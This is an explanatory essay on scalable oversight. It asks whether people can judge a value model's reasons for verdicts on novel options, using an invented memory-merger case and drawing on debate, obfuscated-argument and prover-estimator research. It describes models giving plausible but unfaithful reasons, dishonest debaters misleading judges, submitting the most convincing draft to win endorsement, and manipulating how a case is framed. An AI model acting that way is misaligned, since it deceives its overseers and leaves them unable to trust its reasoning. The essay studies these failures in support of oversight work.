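# Judging an AI's reasons instead of its verdicts on options no one has evaluated

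## Verdicts, reasons and options no one has judged

A value model is a machine-learning model that predicts how good or acceptable people would find an option. Developers train it on human judgments and then use it in place of people, who are slow and expensive to ask. They may use its predictions to train another AI system, rank possible answers, or advise someone making a decision. The model's verdict is its output on an option, which may be a score, a ranking or a word such as "permissible".

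When an option resembles ones that people have already judged, anyone can check the model's verdict against theirs. For a novel option, one unlike any that people have judged, there is no human verdict to compare with. Some researchers have proposed that people should then examine the reasons the model gives for its verdict instead of the option itself.

### How a value model learns

Developers usually train value models on comparisons in which a person sees two options and picks the better one. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) describes three processes that run at the same time. A standard learning algorithm trains an AI agent to act in some environment so as to earn the highest predicted reward. A person compares pairs of short recordings of the agent's behaviour. A neural network adjusts its reward predictions to fit all the choices people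 have made so far, and the agent continues training on the updated predictions.

The link between choices and scores is a formula that statisticians call the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two options, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to about 73%, and a lead of two points to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) applied the method to video games. Each recording lasted about 1.7 seconds, and the annotator could also call a pair equal or impossible to compare.

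The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every option changes no prediction. The Atari researchers also had to rescale their scores at regular intervals, because a model that learns only from comparisons has an arbitrary scale. A high score therefore means that people would probably prefer this option to most of the others, not that they would find it permissible. Somebody has to set the score above which an option counts as permissible, and comparisons do not show what that score should be.

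A language model also acts as a value model when someone asks it whether an act is acceptable. It gives its verdict in words and can state reasons for it, whereas the Atari network could only output a number.

### A merger of memories

Developers can test a value model by keeping some human comparisons out of its training and counting how often the model predicts them correctly. This tests the model only on options like those people have already compared. In Christiano and colleagues' set-up, people also compare recordings of the agent's new behaviour as it learns, so the collection of comparisons keeps growing. Problems arise when people cannot judge the new behaviour, or when their judgments are no longer reliable.

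Take an invented case. A company offers to merge the memories of two consenting people into one continuing person. The customers go in as two and come out as one, with two childhoods and two careers to remember. Nothing in the value model's training data resembles this. Someone asks the model whether the company may offer the service, and the output is "permissible", with three stated reasons:

- both people consent;
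- nobody dies, because both sets of memories continue;
- the company can undo the merger within a year.

These reasons call for different kinds of checking. An engineer could test the claim about undoing the merger. The claim about consent can be partly checked against records, but it also relies on the principle that consent makes this sort of transaction acceptable, which holds for haircuts but not for selling oneself into slavery. The claim that nobody dies depends on the philosophical assumption that a person survives wherever their memories do. People don't ordinarily have to decide whether memories alone are enough, because each body carries one set of memories.

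### Asking people about reasons

We could ask people to judge the merger now, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) gives reasons to doubt that their answers would be reliable. Irving and Askell started from a plan to ask people many questions about what they want, train a model of human values on the answers, and optimise an AI system to do well by that model. Any fault in the answers would pass into the model, and they expected several. Direct answers mostly reflect fast, heuristic judgment, with its biases. People may lack the knowledge a question requires, as when a layperson has to say whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice. Some questions, such as which transit system would be best for a city, take more working out than a person can manage. And the correct answer may depend on the customs of a community that the person doesn't know.

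Someone who hears of the merger for the first time is exposed to at least two of these faults, because they react immediately and don't know what the procedure does to a brain. Wording can also affect their verdict. OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), a short summary of the paper, points out that people's judgments of how wrong an action is can vary with whether the question includes the word "morally". Similarly, people may judge the merger differently if it is described as "one life with both your pasts" rather than "two people ended to make a third".

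Irving and Askell proposed asking people "Do you prefer A or B in light of argument S?" instead of "Do you prefer A or B?", and conjectured that the replies might be more accurate. They said social scientists should test this with real people, and much of the later experimental work in effect does so.

They hoped to get closer to reflective equilibrium, an idea that the philosopher John Rawls made central to moral philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a process of mutual adjustment. A person begins with considered judgments, made while well informed, calm and without a stake in the result, and looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle and a judgment conflict, the person must revise one or the other. For example, someone who believes that lying is always wrong, but also that it would be right to lie to save a life,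 must revise one of those beliefs. Equilibrium is the state in which principles and judgments agree after the person has considered a wide range of arguments and rival principles. The method is attractive for novel options because the principles may also reach cases about which the person had no prior view. The person can then form a new judgment that accepts or rejects what the principle implies.

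Irving and Askell used the term more loosely, for the answer a person would give if they knew their biases, had all the world's knowledge and could think for as long as they liked. They doubted that this is well defined for real people, and they expected people and cultures to keep disagreeing even under those conditions. Showing a judge argument S removes a little of the limitation if S is a good argument.

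Most of their paper concerns debate, a procedure in which two AIs argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. They noted that without an independent source of truth, nobody can measure whether the procedure produced the correct answer. The same difficulty affects any attempt to rely on reasons when the options are novel. They advised researchers to begin with questions that the experimenter can answer and the judge cannot.

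Irving has since returned to the problem with Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They write about AI systems that do safety research, but one of their categories fits the merger well. They call a task fuzzy and hard to supervise if it lacks clear evaluation criteria and human judgment on it is systematically flawed, and they argue that human approval does not indicate correctness on such tasks.

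### Three ways to use a human judge

Irving and Askell's two questions correspond to two ways of using a human judge. A third way leaves out the question about the option.

**Judging the option directly.** The judge hears what the company offers and decides whether it is permissible. They have to think of the relevant considerations themselves, find out or guess the facts, and weigh everything. This gives developers a human verdict that the model did not influence, which they can compare with the model's. The verdict is as good as the judge's unaided thinking about memory-merging.

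**Judging the option in light of an argument.** The judge reads the three reasons and then decides about the merger. They no longer need to come up with the considerations, but they do need to check the ones given, think of any that are missing, and weigh them all against their own reaction. The result is still a verdict on the merger, but it is no longer independent of the model, because the model wrote the argument.

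**Judging the argument alone.** The judge decides whether the claims are true and what they support, without judging the merger itself. An experimenter can hide the verdict by deleting the word "permissible", or leave it visible and tell the judge to set it aside. Hiding works badly when every reason supports the same conclusion, as these three do, because any reader can guess the verdict. It also prevents the judge from saying whether the reasons are good enough for that verdict, so the experimenter has to compare the judge's conclusion with the model's afterwards. Accepting the stated reasons as good grounds for the verdict counts as an endorsement.

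Suppose a judge accepts all three reasons and still finds the merger monstrous. In reflective equilibrium, that reaction gives the judge grounds to go back to the claim that nobody dies and ask whether survival really is a matter of memory. A judge who decides about the merger in light of the argument can also do this, but the third procedure rules it out because the judge must leave the merger out of account.

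Whether setting the verdict aside is a loss depends on how much the first reaction was worth, and philosophers debated a version of this question long before anyone applied it to AI. Rawls proposed discarding judgments that a person makes with hesitation or little confidence, which would cover most first reactions to the merger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics reply that reflection will weed out weak judgments anyway, and that excluding them at the start may leave a person's moral outlook more distorted than before. Setting the verdict aside therefore loses little on Rawls's view but discards evidence on his critics' view.

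*Supervise Process, not Outcomes* makes a related proposal for a wider range of work, including long-range forecasting, policy decisions and theoretical research. It recommends supervising how machine-learning systems reach their answers, partly because a system can learn to game a measure of outcomes.

### Philosophy as the extension of concepts

None of this explains why arguments would help in unfamiliar cases, where the judge has no experience either. *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (Carlsmith, 2026) offers an explanation. Carlsmith is a philosopher at Anthropic, and the essay gives his personal views. He argues that our intuitions and practices settle how a concept applies within a limited range of cases, much as training data do for a model. Beyond that range, we become less sure how it applies. Philosophers propose an analysis of the concept, test it on odd cases, and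 revise the analysis or the intuitions until the two fit. People extend concepts through this kind of reasoning, so it is the thing to examine when an AI extends one, such as the concept of death in the merger case.

Carlsmith does not assume that there is always a correct extension to find. His example is whether people may use pigs for medical experiments. Different value systems give different answers, and so may different ways of developing a single value system. People may still want the extension to follow their own method, even though they could not describe it well. He therefore writes of "human-like" rather than "correct" philosophy. Similarly, a judge of the merger argument may be reporting whether people like them would accept that kind of reasoning on reflection, with no further fact for the report to match. Two careful judges could then disagree without either having made a mistake.

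He also explains why an AI often could not just ask a human. His example is judging when influencing people becomes manipulation that fails to respect their autonomy. A very capable system may face cases too complicated for a human to follow, or have no time to consult anyone. Asking may also raise the same question of manipulation, if the system can predict that one description of the case will get a yes and another a no. The merger is a less extreme novel option, because a paragraph is enough to describe it.

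Carlsmith expects sufficiently advanced AIs to be capable of this kind of philosophy, but he worries more about whether they will be disposed to do it. He suggests collecting examples of excellent human reasoning, especially from people who had to apply a principle to a new case in practice, and having the best available human judges evaluate AI reasoning. The second suggestion relies on people sometimes being able to recognise good arguments they could not have come up with. Where judges can't evaluate the reasoning unaided, he suggests giving them AI assistance and using tools that reveal what goes on inside a model. He admits that these methods are awkward to apply to ethics. Forecasters eventually learn whether their forecasts came true, but nobody gets that kind of feedback about whether a merger was permissible, and later agreement among philosophers is a poor substitute because the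 consensus might be wrong.

### Deciding about one option, or about the model

An argument can convince a reader even if it played no part in producing the verdict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls stated reasons plausible if they convince a reader and faithful if they reflect what produced the verdict. For instance, the value model might have learned to approve of anything its user describes as a voluntary service, and might have generated the argument about memories only because such arguments tend to please. Its reasons would then be plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a courtroom judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in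 such a setting.

Faithfulness matters less if people only want to decide about this one merger. If the consent is real, people survive where their memories do, the company can reverse the procedure, and nothing else weighs against the merger, then it is permissible, whatever went on inside the model. The last condition is the weak point, because the other three could all be true while the argument leaves out the customers' spouses and children, or the possibility that the merged person might not want the procedure reversed.

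To rule out omissions in an argument, a judge usually relies on some knowledge of the arguer. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the product, from process-focused evaluation, which examines the process that produced it, and notes that most real evaluation mixes the two. His example is a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. Those qualities are good evidence only because Bob probably could not invent a story that good. A superintelligent Bob could, so the same story would be much weaker evidence coming from him.

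Whether to trust the model on the next option depends on the process that produced its earlier verdict. Suppose the next request concerns a merger that one of the two people agreed to under pressure from their family. If the earlier verdict depended on consent, the output should change. If it depended on the words "voluntary service", the output will be "permissible" again, and endorsing the earlier argument would not have revealed the problem.

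Much recent work on the moral reasoning of language models has this second aim. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) argues that the moral reasons for an action often matter more than the action itself. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) summarises an argument by Snoswell and colleagues that judging a model's moral competence takes more than checking that its outputs are acceptable. The protocol in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) goes furthest. It puts critical questions to a language model about its answer to a moral dilemma and scores the defence but not the verdict.

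A good defence is evidence about the next case only to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its verdict. In a subset of the 13 language models that *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) covers, the moral justifications did not match the actions the models chose, which suggests that a defence may not be faithful. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) explains that nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers measure faithfulness through proxies, and their conclusions can vary from one task or model to another.

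## Theoretical arguments for and against checking reasons

Even if a value model's stated reasons are faithful, meaning that they are what produced its verdict, a judge still has to tell good reasons from bad ones about an option that nobody has judged before. Theorists have given arguments that people can do this even when they could not have reached the verdict themselves. They have also given arguments for expecting persuasive errors, which are wrong verdicts whose reasons judges accept.

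### Checking a proof and finding one

The case for examining reasons starts from the hope that arguments about what people may do are hard to come up with but easy to check. The factors of a number are like this. Finding out whether 8,051 is prime may take many divisions, but anyone told that 83 × 97 = 8,051 can confirm with one multiplication that it is not.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, expressed this hope in terms of computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory it takes to solve a problem. They replaced the human judge with a simple computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The AI may have unlimited computing power. They asked which questions H can settle with different kinds of help.

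If H works alone, it can settle the questions in the class P, which are those that a computer can answer in polynomial time. This corresponds to training a model to copy people's own answers. If the AI may submit one argument x about the question q, H can settle every question whose answer is yes exactly when

there is an x such that H(q, x) = yes

These questions form the class NP. For the question of whether 8,051 has factors, the pair 83 and 97 is such an x. Now add a second AI, which replies with an argument y for the opposite answer. The condition becomes

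there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes

The first AI wins only if its argument survives every possible reply. If the AIs keep taking turns to reply, and the number of turns grows polynomially with the length of the question, H can settle every question in PSPACE. PSPACE contains all the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most computer scientists believe that NP is larger than P and that PSPACE is larger still, though nobody has proved either.

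The version with two AIs is the debate procedure that Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to test. Each AI states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge might be told to choose the AI that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, and developers would train the AIs by having them debate copies of themselves, much as they train programs to play Go. They could then use the opening answers without holding a debate each time. The procedure relies on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat whether it holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

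A weak judge can settle a large question by judging a debate between two AIs. Suppose Alice, the first AI, claims there are 80,000 primes below a million, when there are really 78,498. She must also say how many are in the lower half of the range and how many are in the upper half. The two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false, and Bob, the second AI, points to a false one. Alice must then divide that half in the same way. After about 20 rounds they disagree about whether one particular number is prime, which the judge can check. Until then the judge has done nothing harder than addition, and the debate is short because Alice and Bob pursue only one disputed half in each round.

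Irving and colleagues call these results only analogies, and the differences matter for value questions. The theorem assumes that both players find their best moves and that the judge never makes a mistake. It also lets the theorist choose a judge to suit the problem, but developers have to use human judges. And the debate must end in something the judge can check. Two AIs cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody shows the judge the coin. In the merger case, a test could settle whether the procedure is reversible but not whether anybody dies, so the judge would have to decide that point by which side was more convincing.

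Some researchers want human understanding as well as correct decisions. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* describes the hope that whenever people rely on a system's answer, a human has fully understood why it is correct and has not deferred much to the model.

### Four ways for the merger argument to be wrong

The value model's three reasons for the merger were consent, the survival of both sets of memories, and the option to undo it within a year. If the verdict is wrong, a judge's chance of noticing depends on the kind of error in the argument.

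A premise may be false. For example, the company may have undone mergers in mice but never in people. The judge can see from the written reasons what to look up, and so has a good chance of catching the error with access to the company's records. Without that access, the judge can only guess whether the premise is true.

A step may be invalid. The second reason goes from "both sets of memories continue" to "nobody dies" without defending the assumption that connects them. A judge can find this gap without knowing anything about brains. Irving and colleagues suggest that a judge might check a step without even understanding its terms, just as anyone can see that if all wugs are blims and all blims are red, then all wugs are red. Their own example is an inference in an advanced branch of mathematics that the judge has never studied. They expect readers to feel uneasy about it, because a step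 can look logical and still contain a flaw.

The argument may leave something out. From the reasons alone, a very attentive judge might notice that if survival is a matter of memory, separating the two sets of memories again may end the life of the merged person, who had both. But the three reasons do not mention that one customer has a young child or that the other has agreed to testify in a trial, so checking them would not reveal either fact. The judge would have to think of these facts unaided, and the argument was supposed to save them that work.

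Finally, the argument may weigh its considerations wrongly. Suppose it includes the child but gives more weight to the consent of two adults. Even if its facts are right and it leaves nothing out, the verdict may be wrong because the child should have counted for more. Judges can check this weighting only against their own sense of how much each consideration matters, and once they have weighed the child against the consent, they have judged the merger. Judges who are told to assess the argument and leave the option aside therefore cannot catch this error.

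Arithmetic doesn't have the last two problems. Once someone has multiplied 83 by 97, no further fact can make 8,051 prime. But further facts can cancel a moral reason. Consent supports the verdict until the judge learns that somebody threatened one of the customers, and the promise to undo the merger supports it until the judge learns that the company is nearly bankrupt. The condition that nothing else weighs against the merger is therefore a claim about every possible objection, like the "for every y" in the formula for two AIs. A judge who sees only one argument cannot check that claim, whereas in a debate somebody else is looking for the objection.

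Irving and colleagues give the example of two AIs, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each reply raises a point the judge had not thought of, and the judge may have felt sure after every one. The debate should therefore continue even after the judge feels sure, until one AI gives up because it believes that no further statement would change the judge's mind. By contrast, someone who reads a single explanation usually stops as soon as they feel sure.

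The rules of a debate can also make omissions harder to expose. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report that when people played the roles of the AIs, a dishonest debater could make a set of claims that were all true but together gave a misleading impression. The honest debater had to choose one claim to attack, and none of them was false. To fix this, Barnes and Christiano added a question to every round, asking which answer is better given everything said in that round, so that the honest debater could attack the overall impression.

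Debate helps less with weighting. Irving and colleagues propose that one AI summarise all the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary. They think this works perfectly when considerations combine simply, for example by addition. If consent counted for +5, reversibility for +2 and the child for −4, Bob could dispute the −4 and the judge could focus on that number. But consent counts for more when people can change their minds, so its weight depends on whether reversal works. Irving and colleagues don't know whether the method gives the right result when considerations interact like this.

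### Submitting the most convincing draft

So far the judge has assessed whatever argument the model happened to produce, but the theoretical reasons to expect persuasive errors are strongest when the model chooses among several arguments.

Take some invented numbers. A value model's verdicts on novel options are right 70% of the time. When judges see one argument for a verdict, they endorse it 80% of the time if the verdict is right and 30% of the time if it is wrong. Out of 1,000 verdicts, 700 are right and judges endorse 560 of those. The other 300 are wrong and judges endorse 90 of them. So 560 of the 650 endorsed verdicts are right, and endorsement has raised confidence in a verdict from 70% to 86%. In general, if p is the share of verdicts that are right, and a and b are the endorsement rates for right and wrong verdicts,

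P(right, given endorsement) = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Now suppose that the model writes five independent drafts for each verdict and submits the most convincing one. Judges don't endorse a wrong verdict only if all five drafts would have failed to convince them, which has a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 17%. They therefore endorse about 83% of wrong verdicts and nearly all right ones. Out of 1,000 verdicts, they now endorse about 700 right ones and 250 wrong ones, so the chance that an endorsed verdict is right falls to 74%.

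With n drafts, the formula uses 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ in place of a and 1 − (1 − b)ⁿ in place of b. Both approach 1 as n grows, so confidence in an accepted verdict falls back towards the initial 70%. The judges are still as accurate on each draft as before, with a 30% chance of being convinced by a draft for a wrong verdict. Rejection becomes much more informative, since only about 0.4% of rejected verdicts are right with the best of five drafts, compared with 40% with one draft. But judges then reject only about 5% of verdicts, so they seldom get this information.

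The calculation assumes that the model chooses a verdict before it drafts the arguments, that the drafts succeed or fail independently, and that the model can predict which one the judge would accept. If it submitted a draft at random instead, confidence would return to 86%. If the drafts were near copies of one another, the judge would be only slightly more likely to accept at least one of five than to accept a single draft. The calculation also assumes that the model writes five drafts for right verdicts too. If it wrote the extra drafts only for wrong verdicts, an endorsed verdict would be right 69% of the time, slightly less often than a verdict that nobody had checked.

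The same drafts would be useful if the judge saw all five. Suppose the judge accepts a verdict only when it finds at least four drafts convincing. It then accepts 74% of right verdicts and 3% of wrong ones, and 98% of the verdicts it accepts are right. The 98% depends heavily on the drafts being independent. Five arguments by one model may well omit the same consideration, and a judge who misses the omission in one will probably miss it in all of them.

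A developer who trains a model to win endorsement selects this way among many thousands of arguments. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that training an AI to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive. They reply that the problem isn't unique to debate, since ordinary reinforcement learning agents already learn to exploit flaws in their reward measures. In debate, at least, another AI of similar ability gains by exposing the deception.

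Nobody can measure these rates for novel options, so an experimenter has to estimate them on questions with known answers and assume they carry over.

### Judges above and below a threshold

How much an argument helps also depends on who is judging. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A strong judge can follow reasoning they could not have produced, and can check it for consistency with itself and with facts they can look up. Even a biased judge may do well if they are willing to adjust once somebody points out the bias. But a judge who readily accepts statements that reinforce a prejudice will reward debaters for making them, and the result may be more biased than the judge's unaided opinion. Irving and Askell therefore conjecture that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it.

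Irving and colleagues say their conjecture that debate works above some threshold of judging ability is only an intuition. There could be a large region between judges who are too weak and judges who are good enough, and the threshold could vary so much between questions that even good judges fall short on many. A judge might be well above the threshold for a question about fraud and below it for a question about people they despise. The complexity results give the conjecture some support, since they imply that beyond some level of judging ability only the AIs' own capacity limits debate. Irving and colleagues left open whether people reach that level.

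The formula implies that endorsement raises confidence in a verdict only if judges accept reasons for right verdicts more often than reasons for wrong ones. If judges accepted 40% of the reasons for right verdicts and 60% of the reasons for wrong ones, an endorsed verdict would be right 61% of the time, compared with 70% for verdicts overall. A developer who trusted endorsements would then do worse than one who ignored them.

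Voting among judges has a threshold too. Condorcet's jury theorem applies to groups whose members vote independently and have the same chance of being right. If each of 11 judges is right 60% of the time, their majority is right about 75% of the time, but if each is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 25% of the time. So adding judges helps on questions that people tend to get right and does harm on questions they tend to get wrong.

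Irving and Askell suggest selecting and training better judges, drawing on research on forecasting. In that research, some amateurs predicted world events better than many professionals and kept their advantage over several years. Brief training in probability also improved ordinary forecasters for a year or more. Irving and Askell imagine "superjudges" who would be similarly good at judging debates. But researchers could identify the best forecasters because the events they predicted either happened or didn't. Identifying the best judges of mergers would require knowing which mergers are permissible.

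### Errors that neither side can locate

Even a strong judge in a debate relies on the opposing AI to find the flaw in an argument. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an obfuscated argument, which contains a fatal error that nobody can locate.

Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a number hundreds of digits long that is the product of two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it has no prime factors. Bob knows she is wrong, because a fast test shows that the number is not prime without finding its factors. Alice divides her claim into two parts, that there is no factor below some number X and that there is none above it. One of these must be false, but Bob can't reliably say which without factoring RSA-2048, and nobody knows how to do that in a feasible amount of time, so he can only insist that there is a mistake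 somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this trick would work, because Bob could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They found it harder to distinguish honest from dishonest arguments about physics problems.

They also give a method for defending an answer that may be false. The debater picks a smaller claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim is true and supports the answer, then defends the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made so many false assumptions that almost anything follows from them.

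Something similar can happen in an argument about the merger. Alice might argue that moving a single memory from one person to another kills nobody, that moving one more makes no difference, and so on for a hundred thousand memories. Bob may be certain that one of the two people has died by the end, but unable to say which memory made the difference. If the judge checks individual steps at random, each will seem fine. Yet some correct arguments are also long chains in which a few errors would invalidate the whole argument, so the judge cannot reject an argument just because it is long and fragile.

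The PSPACE result does not rule this out, because it assumes debaters have unlimited computing power, and an unlimited Bob could factor RSA-2048. Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the honest debater's computing power is limited, people can trust essentially only the conclusions that the debater has the resources to verify. This shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, which is roughly NP with a judge who can also make random checks.

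The protocol of Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by requiring the AI to write out its whole argument. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that a version of the argument that a human can judge may be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own reasoning is short.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, gave the two AIs different jobs. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each subclaim a probability and does not have to find the false one. Alice then chooses a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gets a reward proportional to the size of his error if she is right about the direction, and loses the same amount if she is wrong. They break down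 the chosen subclaim in the same way, for larger rewards each time, until they reach a question small enough for a human to answer.

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither AI can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob loses unless he picks the false one. Under the new rules, he gives each subclaim a 99% chance of being true and also states that exactly one is false, so the argument fails. Whichever subclaim Alice chooses is almost certainly true, in which case Bob's estimate is off by only one percentage point and Alice gains almost nothing by continuing.

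The theorem has two parts. First, whatever strategy a dishonest Alice uses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward low and needs not much more computation than hers, even if she deliberately obfuscates. Second, an honest Alice can win reliably only if her argument is stable and she can answer every subclaim she relies on.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favourable studies to remove the majority, so the claim is ρ-stable with ρ = 4 however many studies there are. By contrast, if a conclusion requires all of its 50 subclaims to be true, a 2% chance of error in each could make the conclusion certainly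 false, so ρ is 50. The protocol saves much effort only when ρ is far smaller than the number of subclaims.

If Alice can't find a stable way to make a correct argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe kind of mistake, since the protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones. They also think people should be suspicious of any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. Many people would be similarly suspicious of the argument that moves one memory at a time. But a good moral argument might have the same form, and then its conclusion would never be endorsed.

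An earlier preprint's definition of stability caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem's estimate of Bob's effort includes a factor of 8 for each subclaim in a round, which comes to 512 for three subclaims and more than a billion for ten. In theory, then, the protocol is practical only when each round has few subclaims. A verdict that depends on weighing many considerations together is harder to divide this way.

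The theorem also treats human answers to the smallest questions as correct by definition. If people systematically misjudge those questions, an honest prover and a careful estimator will reach a systematically wrong verdict.

### Judges on unfamiliar ground

A value model can fail on inputs unlike those it learned from, and people's values may fail in the same way. Moral reactions to death developed in a world where nobody could put two lifetimes of memories into one body, and those reactions may be almost arbitrary when somebody can. Researchers can search for adversarial examples, which are images that a classifier gets wrong. Searching for the argument that people find most convincing is much the same, with people in place of the classifier. The search could find arguments that are wrong and nearly irresistible, even if the developers intended no manipulation and the model was only trying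 to help.

Unlike image classifiers, people can notice that a case is strange, distrust their first reaction and think for longer. Explicit reasoning has also served people well in conditions very different from those in which their instincts evolved. These are reasons to hope that people can judge an AI's reasons well, but instinct and reasoning can go wrong together, as when people look for reasons to believe what they already want to believe. People's defences against bad arguments also developed in response to other people, who could not test thousands of versions of an argument before making it, whereas an AI might be able to.

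Another reply is that people don't have to decide. Irving and Askell suggest that when an AI recognises that a question depends on something disputed or uncertain, it can choose an action that is acceptable either way, or wait for people to deliberate further. They think inaction is usually a safe fallback, though not always the best option. Waiting would work for the merger, which the company can postpone, but not for a driver whose brakes have failed.

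Carlsmith adds that the less clear it is how a concept applies to a case, the less the question often matters. Somebody who values life need not worry much about whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive. There may be no answer, and the features that make it a borderline case may also make it less important. The merger is a difficult exception because it is unclear whether anybody dies, yet the question matters a great deal.

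Carlsmith's point that ethics provides no empirical feedback is harder to answer. Other fields also lack feedback on their most important questions, but researchers there can use substitutes that ethics doesn't offer. They can grade forecasts about next month to learn who to trust about the next decade, or check whether arguments for the safety of a minor product turned out to be sound.

One response is to train and test judges on questions with answer keys and hope that the skill carries over. Irving and Askell list whether it would as an open question. Expertise in one field often fails to transfer to another, but they think that the ability to evaluate arguments might. They also describe a way to test judges when the experimenter knows only part of the answer. In one hiring study, researchers sent employers about 5,000 applications with randomly assigned white-sounding or African American-sounding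 names, and the name significantly changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers ought to have called, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could likewise change the nationality of the merger's customers and see whether judges still endorse the argument. This test can expose bad judging, but it cannot detect an error that judges make in every version.

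Carlsmith's other worry, that the description of a case may steer the answer, becomes more serious as AIs become more capable. He expects advanced AIs to be far better at predicting and controlling people's reactions than parents are with children or advertisers with consumers. Debate offers some protection, since the judge hears two descriptions and each AI can object to the other's. Irving and colleagues would also keep the statements short, because they think a single short sentence probably can't take control of anyone's mind, and would let an AI win by pointing out an attempt to do so.

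But the judge has to decide whether a complaint of manipulation is fair. Carlsmith notes that emotional rhetoric is harder to classify as manipulation than brainwashing is. If Alice describes the merger as "one life with both your pasts" and Bob objects that this is emotive, the judge has to decide whether the description is manipulative, which is as open a question as the merger itself. An experimenter could show different descriptions to different groups. If the groups reach different conclusions, that suggests endorsement depends on the wording, though it does not show which group is right.

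### Rejecting reasons because of the conclusion

Judges can also be too hard to persuade. Irving and colleagues ask whether anything one debater says would help if the other opens with a false statement that the judge already believes. They cite belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. They also remark that someone could trust debate to tell cats from dogs and still doubt that it would free people from mistaken moral sentiments.

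However, rejecting an argument because of its conclusion can be rational. Suppose the merger argument is valid and has three premises, and a judge thinks each premise is 90% likely to be true. The chance that at least one premise is false is then at most 30%, so the judge should think it at least 70% likely that the merger is permissible. If the same judge is 95% sure that the merger is wrong, at least one of these opinions has to change. Logic does not determine which, so the judge may accept the merger or may conclude that one of the premises was less certain than it seemed.

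Philosophers often reason backwards from a conclusion to the principles that imply it. Derek Parfit showed that some plausible principles about the value of populations imply that a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of people with excellent lives. He called this the Repugnant Conclusion. Many philosophers have taken it as a reason to give up one of the principles, while others accept it. Carlsmith describes reflective equilibrium as usually giving intuitions substantial but finite weight. The simplicity and intuitive appeal of the principles also count.

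People disagree about how much weight to give an intuition that is mainly revulsion. The bioethicist Leon Kass argued in the debate over human cloning that repugnance can express a wisdom that people can't put into words. On this view, a judge who finds the merger monstrous and can't say why may have noticed a consideration that the argument leaves out. Critics reply that people have felt the same revulsion towards interracial marriage, and that it was no guide to what was wrong. They can add that a reaction formed by familiar cases deserves no special trust in an unfamiliar one. Kass's supporters can answer that a clever argument deserves no special trust there either, and that a strong reluctance to do something terrible has often protected people from bad theories.

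It helps to ask the judge which premise they now doubt. Someone repelled by the merger may test the assumption that memories are enough for survival on another case. If the company copied your memories into a stranger and left you unharmed, the stranger would not become you. So memories alone are not enough, and the judge can reject the argument without relying on their feelings about mergers. A judge who finds no such reason is in a harder position, because they may have sensed an omission they cannot identify or may merely dislike what is strange.

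Suppose revulsion halves both of the earlier endorsement rates, so judges accept 40% of arguments for right verdicts and 15% of arguments for wrong ones. An endorsed verdict is still right 86% of the time, but a rejected one is right 62% of the time, up from 40%, so a rejection is weak evidence against a verdict. Suppose instead that revulsion mostly picks out wrong verdicts, and the rates fall to 70% and 10%. Then an endorsed verdict is right 94% of the time, and telling judges to ignore their revulsion would make their judgments worse.

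## Experiments in which a judge sees one explanation

An experimenter who has an answer key that the judges can't see can easily measure how often the judges endorse right verdicts and how often they endorse wrong ones.

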